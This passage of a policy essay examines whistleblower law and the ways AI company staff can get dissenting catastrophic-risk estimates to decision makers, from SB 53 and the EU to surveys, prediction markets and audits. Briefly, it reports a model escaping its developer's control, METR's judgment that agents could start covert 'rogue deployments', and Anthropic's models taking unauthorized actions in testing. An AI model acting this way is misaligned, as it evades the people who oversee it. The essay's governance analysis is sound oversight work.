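- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
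- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the research organization LawAI, says this could include anyone who works on information security or only a few specialists in catastrophic risk, and that a court may have to decide. LawAI adds that the law leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behavior. Any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 itself is protected.

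A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague who has the power to investigate. Journalists and outside safety researchers are not on the list, although the "Right to Warn" letter had called for a way to report to independent experts.

Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must update the sender every month. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Quarterly reports could have helped OpenAI's board in 2023, when directors learned of one safety breach from an employee in a hallway. But a concern raised just after a briefing might not reach directors for three months, and the model it concerns might be public by then.

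AIWI found that OpenAI's January 2026 policy promised neither the monthly updates nor the quarterly reports. OpenAI may provide both in practice, but employees can't tell from the policy.

If a company punishes a covered employee, the employee must first show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. This burden of proof is a strong protection, but the fine is much weaker, since up to $10,000 per violation is very little for a large AI company. A successful lawsuit could cost the company more.

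The attorney general's power to act on a warning is also limited. LawAI argues that the office has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. The office can pass a report to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies, but that could take longer than the company needs to release the model.

The law may still improve how companies handle reports internally. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, cite research showing that companies improve their internal reporting policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously. Koch leads AIWI, which campaigns for such laws, but the argument is plausible because companies usually prefer to learn about a problem before the attorney general does.

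### Other US states and federal law

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets requirements for companies' safety frameworks that closely follow SB 53's, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The Act does not seem to copy SB 53's protections for staff, but New York employees can rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which LawAI considers broader than California's in some respects. It covers contractors and protects people who report a serious danger to even one person.

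Illinois's general whistleblower act also protects staff in the state, whether or not its new AI law, SB 315, does. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) quotes the act, which applies to a good-faith belief that an activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety."

Federal law protects railroad workers who report a hazardous condition in good faith, but no equivalent federal law covers AI researchers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with some bipartisan support, was meant to fill this gap. AIWI reported in January 2026 that Congress had not enacted it, and it does not seem to have become law since. Securities law may protect an employee who can describe a concern as the company misleading investors, but one such law, the Dodd-Frank Act, does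 not protect employees from retaliation if they report only inside the company and not to the SEC.

Existing laws also fit AI companies poorly in other ways. According to AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), some states don't consistently protect warnings that employees give as part of their jobs, so employers can argue that a safety researcher who reports a danger was only doing assigned work. Many AI staff also receive much of their pay in shares or depend on their employer for a visa, so they can lose far more than a salary if they lose their jobs.

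### The European route

The EU launched an online tool for reporting AI companies securely in November 2025. The EU's general whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of EU law, and it has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*.

The researcher with the 2% estimate would therefore need to connect it to a possible breach. This may be easier than it sounds, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The researcher could argue that a company failed to do this if it ignored good evidence for a 2% risk. OpenAI tells its European staff that they are protected even when it is unclear how the law applies.

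The European Commission can also do more than California's attorney general. Under the AI Act, it can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe and fine the company if it refuses. But OpenAI applies its European terms in EU countries where it has at least 50 employees, so a researcher in San Francisco may not benefit from them.

### Going public

An employee can also warn the public, which has no formal power to stop a release but can pressure the people who do. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. This protects criticism, but not necessarily the disclosure of confidential test results, which may be the only persuasive evidence.

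OpenAI treats unauthorized disclosure to outsiders, including the media, as misconduct. EU law sometimes protects people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to the press, so an American researcher who gives a journalist the evidence for a 2% estimate takes a much greater risk than one who gives it to the attorney general.

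### Where a 2% estimate would get a hearing

The table applies these rules to the researcher's disagreement with the company's leaders.

| Channel | Would it accept the estimate? | Could the recipient stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or safety team | Yes | Usually only by persuading leaders |
| OpenAI's Integrity Line | Yes, as an AI safety concern | No, but Compliance can send it to people who could |
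| Criticism of an Anthropic Risk Report | Yes, if a report is in progress | Yes |
| Anthropic's channel for policy breaches | Probably not | Yes, if the Responsible Scaling Officer agrees |
| Alphabet Helpline | Unclear, since it is for suspected violations | No |
| California's attorney general | Yes, if the danger meets SB 53's definition | Probably not without a violation |
| EU tool | Only as a possible breach of EU law | Yes, within the EU |

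OpenAI's hotline most clearly covers the 2% estimate, because its definition of a safety concern includes any good-faith worry that a model could harm people. But reporting the estimate may not achieve much if leaders have already heard and rejected it, because Compliance can then correctly conclude that the right people made the decision with enough information. OpenAI also tells staff that when leaders have decided in good faith after a real debate, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong."

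An investigator can settle a misconduct report by comparing what someone did with a rule, but settling a disagreement over whether a risk is 2% or 0.01% requires examining the evidence behind both numbers. NASA's dissent process at least requires the two sides to write down why they disagree and a higher manager to answer in writing. OpenAI promises to tell the employee who raised a concern when its review is over, but it doesn't promise to explain why leaders preferred their own estimate.

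A company could create a rule that covers many of these disputes by stating the highest risk it will accept. If it had promised never to release a model with more than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the researcher could report a likely breach of that promise, and an investigator would have to examine the risk estimate. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Unless a company states a numerical limit, a researcher can't show that it has exceeded one.

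California's SB 53 similarly doesn't define how likely a "material" risk must be. The researcher's lawyer could argue that a 2% chance of killing more than 50 people is plainly material, while the company's lawyer could answer that the true chance is 1 in 10,000. The researcher needs "reasonable cause" for the belief to be protected from retaliation, so test results would be much safer to rely on than intuition. The internal channel requires only good faith, and LawAI warns that someone could therefore use it properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

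The 50-person threshold also produces odd results. A 2% chance of killing 51 people, or about one expected death, might qualify as catastrophic. A model certain to kill 40 people would not, although its expected toll would be nearly 40 times higher.

Whoever screens the report should not drop it just because the leaders are more likely to be right. If a director gave the researcher's 2% estimate a 10% chance of being right and the leaders' 0.01% estimate a 90% chance, the director would put the risk at about 0.21% (0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.01%). That is about 21 times the leaders' figure and could easily change the director's decision.

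### Why companies want confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some safety disputes private. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising a concern from revealing trade secrets, which it forbids partly because its technology matters to US national security. A detailed warning about a model's ability to design weapons could help someone build them. Transformer adds that executives reasonably fear their companies would become unmanageable if any employee could release secrets and call it whistleblowing. OpenAI raised similar concerns about confidential information when it dismissed three safety researchers in 2026.

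These reasons weigh heavily against publishing the details, but much less against sharing them with a regulator. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before sharing them. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets staff ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information.

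Confidentiality can also protect honest discussion. A researcher may hesitate to put a risk estimate such as "2%" in a memo that could end up in a newspaper, and a manager may hesitate to ask for one. But staff who have no trusted internal channel may be more likely to go to the press. James Ball, who wrote the Transformer article and has worked with many whistleblowers, reports that almost all of them had tried an official channel first. His experience doesn't show how often internal channels fail, because journalists don't meet staff whose companies fixed the problem. But it suggests that a company worried about leaks should want its own channel to work.

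None of these reasons justifies hiding the reporting policy itself. Some companies have been very defensive about it, and Koch told Transformer that one sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for publication. A company could also publish usage figures without revealing secrets. It could report that staff raised 40 safety concerns in a year, that six reached the board and that two delayed a release, without describing the models involved. If there were only one or two reports, colleagues might guess who made them, so a small company might have to combine figures from several years.

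## How could a dissenting risk estimate reach the people who decide?

A risk estimate is harder to pass on than a complaint, because a chief executive who hears "2%" needs to know what event the number refers to, how many colleagues agree with it and why. Companies could collect these estimates through methods such as private surveys and betting markets. No AI company seems to have published a case in which staff estimates of catastrophic risk changed a release.

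### Asking staff privately

In expert elicitation, an organizer collects probability estimates from people who know the system. A typical version has five steps:

1. The organizer defines the event and the period.
2. Each expert privately writes down a probability and the reasons for it.
3. The organizer circulates the answers and reasons without names.
4. The experts discuss the reasons, then privately revise their estimates.
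5. The organizer reports all the final estimates and the main reasons behind them.

The estimates should be private because people judge an answer partly by the rank of whoever gives it. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) describes a 1950s experiment with Navy bombing crews. When the pilot knew the correct answer, 94% of the group accepted it, compared with 80% when the navigator knew it and 63% when the gunner did. Leaving out names removes this bias, and the organizer can still note, for example, that an estimate came from someone who ran the tests for hacking ability.

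Asking experts for estimates works poorly when they all rely on the same information. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that in an internal betting market at Google, the bets of people who sat within a few feet of each other were strongly correlated. Ten estimates from one team may therefore be less informative than three from different buildings. Experts also get almost no feedback on catastrophes. An organizer can test them on questions with known answers, such as how soon outsiders broke the last model's safeguards, but someone who does well on those may still judge rare disasters badly.

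### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

No AI company seems to publish its staff's estimates of the probability of a catastrophe. Anthropic comes closest, having included staff surveys in its model reports since at least May 2025. In February 2026, it relied mainly on one such survey to rate a catastrophic risk as "very low". The risk was that its models would automate research and development, which could speed up dangerous technology faster than society could adapt.

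METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 was close to automating research. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reasoned that if the model couldn't do this, it wasn't close to automating research.

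The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 1% and at 49% had to choose the same answer. Eleven of the 16 chose it at first. Anthropic then messaged the other five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted that as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

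METR also thought the wording encouraged reassuring answers, because the survey asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Messaging only the employees who had given worrying answers could have had the same effect, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure. It recommended using neutral wording, surveying more people, and either adding a "<1%" option or letting respondents enter any percentage. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field.

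Even a unanimous answer from 16 people would be weak evidence of what the rest of the company thinks. If 5% of technical staff disagreed, a random sample of 16 would have a 44% chance of including no dissenters (0.95¹⁶). Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers for a study of how they use Claude at work. A random sample of that size would have only about a 1 in 900 chance of including no dissenters.

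Anthropic's verbal risk ratings are also hard to dispute. In August 2026 it raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Two months earlier, Anthropic (2026) had corrected the summary of another document from "low" to "very low" to match the analysis inside it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the August report, notes that these words have no strict definition. A researcher who puts a risk at 2% can't tell whether "low" contradicts that estimate.

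Anthropic wrote of automated research in August that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood." Directors most need to see the range of estimates when experts disagree. Anthropic did give a range for one danger, a catastrophe from a new kind of biological weapon. It treated 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate and cited others as low as 1 in 20,000, which is 400 times lower. A count of how many employees favored each end, with their reasons, would be even more useful.

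### How an average can decide a release

Suppose ten employees estimate the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe. Seven say 0.1% and three say 10%. The company has promised not to release a model if the risk is above 1%.

| Summary of the ten estimates | Result | Below the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle of the list) | 0.1% | Yes |
| Geometric mean (the tenth root of all ten multiplied together) | 0.4% | Yes |
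| Mean (the ordinary average) | 3.1% | No |

Whoever chooses the summary therefore decides whether the company releases the model, perhaps without realizing it.

Each summary rests on a different assumption. The median doesn't depend on how high the three estimates are, and would still be 0.1% if they were 90%. The geometric mean is appropriate if the ten estimates are rough measurements of the same quantity, each too high or too low by some factor. The arithmetic mean is appropriate if the experts hold competing theories and each of the ten is equally likely to be right.

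The mean is probably the best way to combine the estimates here, because the two groups are so far apart that they must disagree about something basic. If the three who estimate 10% are right, the risk is 10%, and otherwise it is 0.1%. The overall risk therefore stays below the 1% limit only if the chance that the three are right is under about 9% (0.09 × 10% + 0.91 × 0.1% ≈ 1%). A leader who respects the limit and releases the model is claiming to be more than 90% sure that the three are wrong.

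The mean also gives one person a lot of power. If nine people said 0.1% and one said 10%, the mean would be just under 1.1%, and that one person would block the release. Under the median, even four of the ten saying 10% could not block it.

When three people out of ten give dissenting risk estimates, no formula can show whether they know something the others don't. They may have run a test that the other seven only read about, in which case their estimates deserve extra weight. Or all three may have relied on one alarming memo that contains a mistake. Leaders can find out only if they see all ten estimates and the reasons for them.

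### Betting on the answer

A prediction market lets people bet on future events. In a simple version, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 20 cents suggests that traders think the event has about a 20% chance. An employee who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, without having to contradict a manager.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed third firm, which an earlier version of the paper (2013) identified as Koch Industries. The markets beat the experts' forecasts at all three. The largest improvement was in Ford's forecasts of weekly car sales, where the markets' mean squared error was 25% lower, although a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

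Google's leaders acted on unwelcome news from one of the company's markets. The company had failed for six quarters in a row to hire an executive for an important project, and employees had bet heavily that it would fail again. At a company meeting, a senior executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Google changed its plans for the job and filled it the next quarter. But it is much easier to admit a hiring problem than to admit that a finished product may be deadly.

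Google's markets were also too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time. Members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades and tended to bet on success. More experienced traders bet against this optimism, which had essentially disappeared by the end of the period studied. So the people closest to a project, whose knowledge leaders most want, were among the more biased, and it took other well-informed employees to correct the market's prices.

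Prediction markets on catastrophes have worse problems. Nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die, so the contract's price would be close to zero whatever traders believed. For a smaller disaster, suppose a contract that pays $1 if it happens is priced at 1 cent, but a trader thinks the true risk is 0.1%. To bet against the disaster, the trader has to tie up 99 cents for an expected profit of 0.9 cents, which is hardly worthwhile. A market with large enough stakes could even reward an employee for letting a disaster happen.

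Swings in traders' mood would also hide a small risk. On days when Google's share price rose by 2%, its prediction market's prices for good outcomes were 3 to 4 percentage points higher than usual. An error of that size matters little for a project with a 60% chance of meeting its deadline, but it makes the market useless for telling a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk.

A company could run prediction markets on warning signs that are common enough for bets to settle quickly. Employees might bet on whether outside testers will get around a model's safeguards within 30 days, or whether the model will take an unauthorized action in its first three months. Leaders would learn whether staff trust the safeguards and who forecasts well, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

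Secrecy limits even these markets. Google invited all its employees to trade, so it left out goals that were too confidential, but the markets still covered more than 60% of its company-wide goals. At an AI company, few employees may know about the models for which such a market is most needed.

Companies have not reliably kept their prediction markets running. Information Transfer Economics (2015) relays a comment by Robin Hanson, an economist who has long promoted prediction markets, that the firms in the study had discontinued theirs. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) notes that Google later started a new one. A market price also doesn't explain the forecast, so leaders would learn that staff expect trouble but not what to fix. Markets are therefore better as a check on elicitation than as a replacement for it.

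### Putting the disagreement in writing

Judges who disagree with a court's ruling can publish a dissenting opinion alongside it. A company could likewise attach the dissenters' written case to a release decision, so that everyone who approves the release receives both. NASA's formal dissent process already requires a joint write-up of a dispute, but a separate document would let dissenters make their case in their own words.

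Managers might prefer to appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the plan, because this avoids the bad feeling that real disagreement can cause. But it seems to work less well. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared problem-solving groups that included a person who really disagreed with groups that included a devil's advocate. Some groups knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate didn't, and some didn't know the advocate's private view. Groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three kinds of advocate.

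An earlier study by Nemeth's group suggests a reason. People who heard a devil's advocate mostly came up with new arguments for what they already believed. Even an advocate who believed the assigned position was less effective than a real dissenter, so listeners may discount an argument when they know someone was told to make it. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth adds that real dissent leads people to consider more information and alternatives, even when the dissenter is wrong.

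Other researchers found a similar pattern among 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favorite option. None of these experiments measured whether dissent makes risk estimates more accurate, and the groups had much less at stake than a company preparing a launch. The results are still a good reason to look for employees who actually disagree before appointing a devil's advocate.

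When nobody disagrees with a decision, Nemeth recommends writing a long argument against it. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm where, after choosing a stock, staff spend several days writing such a memo and then have to defend it under questioning. The example comes from one company and is not a test of the method.

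Anthropic (2025) published something close to a minority report. It released a pilot report on the risk of its Claude Opus 4 model sabotaging the company's work, together with critical reviews by METR and by an internal group, the Alignment Stress-Testing team. The team that wrote the report largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern, and Anthropic published without waiting for everyone to agree. This is a good precedent because readers could compare the two sides. But the internal reviewers were assigned to criticize the report, so their review does not show how many other employees disagreed.

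Companies could include the minority's case in risk reports they already have to write. As Delaney and colleagues explain, California, New York and the EU all require reports on the risks of models that companies use internally. Delaney and colleagues suggest giving regulators the details of insider threats in a confidential annex, and a company could handle the sensitive parts of a dissent the same way.

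### Auditors and outside assessors

A company's internal audit department is well placed to check whether a written case reaches the people it is meant for, because it reviews the company's risk management and reports directly to the board. Banks and listed companies already have such departments. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how one could work at an AI company. The head of audit would propose a list of reviews for the board to approve. Auditors would then interview staff, read incident records and examine test results.

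An auditor who doesn't know whether a risk is 2% or 0.01% can still check whether anyone asked the staff about it, whether a manager changed their answers, and whether the people who approved the release had read them. Gomez and colleagues rate this kind of audit, of how a company makes decisions, as the cheapest and the slowest to go out of date. Audits of the models themselves give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce experts, and their results go out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards.

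Auditors can easily arrive too late. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit might examine a release process that the company had already used three times. They also write that outside auditors have less reason to please the company, but hiring them gives more people access to its secrets. One compromise is for an internal head of audit to bring in outside specialists and limit what each can see.

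Some assessors work for outside organizations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

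The terms of such a review matter because an assessor who knows that a client can block publication has a reason to be gentle. The four companies had no right to approve METR's final report, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter from the campaign group Secure AI Now. But Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its survey of 16 employees, although it did not do so and removed nothing.

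Assessors should also be free to choose which employees they interview and to interview them without managers in the room. The Starliner investigators, who interviewed line engineers, heard far more about discouraged dissent than NASA's safety panel had. But someone has to request even a good review, and thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 Risk Report.

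### A procedure for an AI release

The procedure proposed below combines the most promising parts of these methods. No company seems to have tried the whole procedure.

1. **Define the event and the limit.** The board approves a precise question, such as the chance that this model, with its planned safeguards, will contribute to an incident that kills more than 50 people within a year of release. The official who will decide on the release states the highest acceptable probability before seeing any estimates.
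2. **Collect private estimates.** Someone outside the release team asks everyone who tested the model, plus a random sample of other technical staff, for a percentage and a short explanation. The organizer circulates the explanations without names, lets people revise their numbers, and keeps both sets.
3. **Ask the highest group for a written case.** Employees whose estimates are above the limit get a few working days and access to the relevant test results. Colleagues with lower estimates can write a reply.
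4. **Require a written answer.** The official gives their own estimate and explains which of the group's reasons they reject, and why. The model stays unreleased until they do.
5. **Send everything to the board.** Directors receive all the estimates, the written case, any reply and the official's answer before the release. Auditors later check that nobody changed or removed anything.

In the example of ten employees, the three who said 10% would write the case for that estimate. The official could not answer by citing the median of 0.1%, and would have to give a reason for being more than 90% sure that the three are wrong.

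### What could go wrong

Leaders and employees could both try to game the procedure. Leaders might define the event so narrowly that it almost never happens, or survey only confident employees. To prevent this, the board approves the question and the organizer draws part of the sample at random. An employee who believes the risk is 2% might write 50% to get attention. But the mean doesn't automatically decide the release, and the employee would have to help defend the 50% in writing to colleagues who know the system.

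Leaks are harder to prevent. A newspaper that obtained the figure of 10% might leave out the seven people who said 0.1%, and employees who feared this might give lower numbers. The company can limit the damage by keeping dangerous technical details in a separate document that fewer people see. Removing names only partly protects dissenters, since colleagues in a small group may recognize an argument. Only the organizer should therefore know who gave each estimate, unless the dissenters choose to sign their case. Anthropic's survey did not work this way, because the company knew which five employees to message.

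The company's lawyers may object that a court could later order it to hand over the documents. Because of hindsight bias, a jury that saw a 10% estimate beside a decision to release might find the company negligent even if the decision had been reasonable. This serious objection could persuade a company never to ask its staff for numbers.

Having no documents is also risky, because investigators will ask who knew about a danger whether or not the company kept a record. After Anthropic's models took unauthorized actions during testing in 2026, members of Congress asked whether anyone at the company or its testing contractor had noticed anything unusual beforehand. Rep. Casar's office repeated the question in a follow-up letter because Anthropic's first reply had not addressed it. In such an inquiry, an official's careful written answer may be the company's best defense. Lawmakers could also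 bar courts from treating a staff estimate as proof of negligence but still let them use the underlying test results.

False alarms would be common, and leaders may stop reading the warnings. Forecasts of smaller events can show sooner whose warnings deserve attention. Suppose an employee gives a 20% chance to each of 20 independent warning signs, and none of them appears. That would happen only about 1% of the time if the estimates were right (0.8²⁰), so leaders would have reason to trust that employee's other estimates less. Each false alarm also does fairly little harm, because a high estimate leads to a few days of writing, not a cancelled release.

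Finally, a leader could read the 10% estimate, answer it and release the model anyway. Michael Griffin did much the same when he launched the Shuttle in 2006 over two officials' objections, and such a decision may be right. The procedure would still ensure that directors knew about the disagreement in time to act. For a stronger check, a company could require board approval whenever at least a fifth of those surveyed put the risk above the limit.

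Directors can be as optimistic as the executives they supervise, and may also approve the release. Employees covered by SB 53 could then report their concern to California's attorney general. The report would be much stronger if it included a dated estimate with written reasons rather than someone's memory of a meeting.
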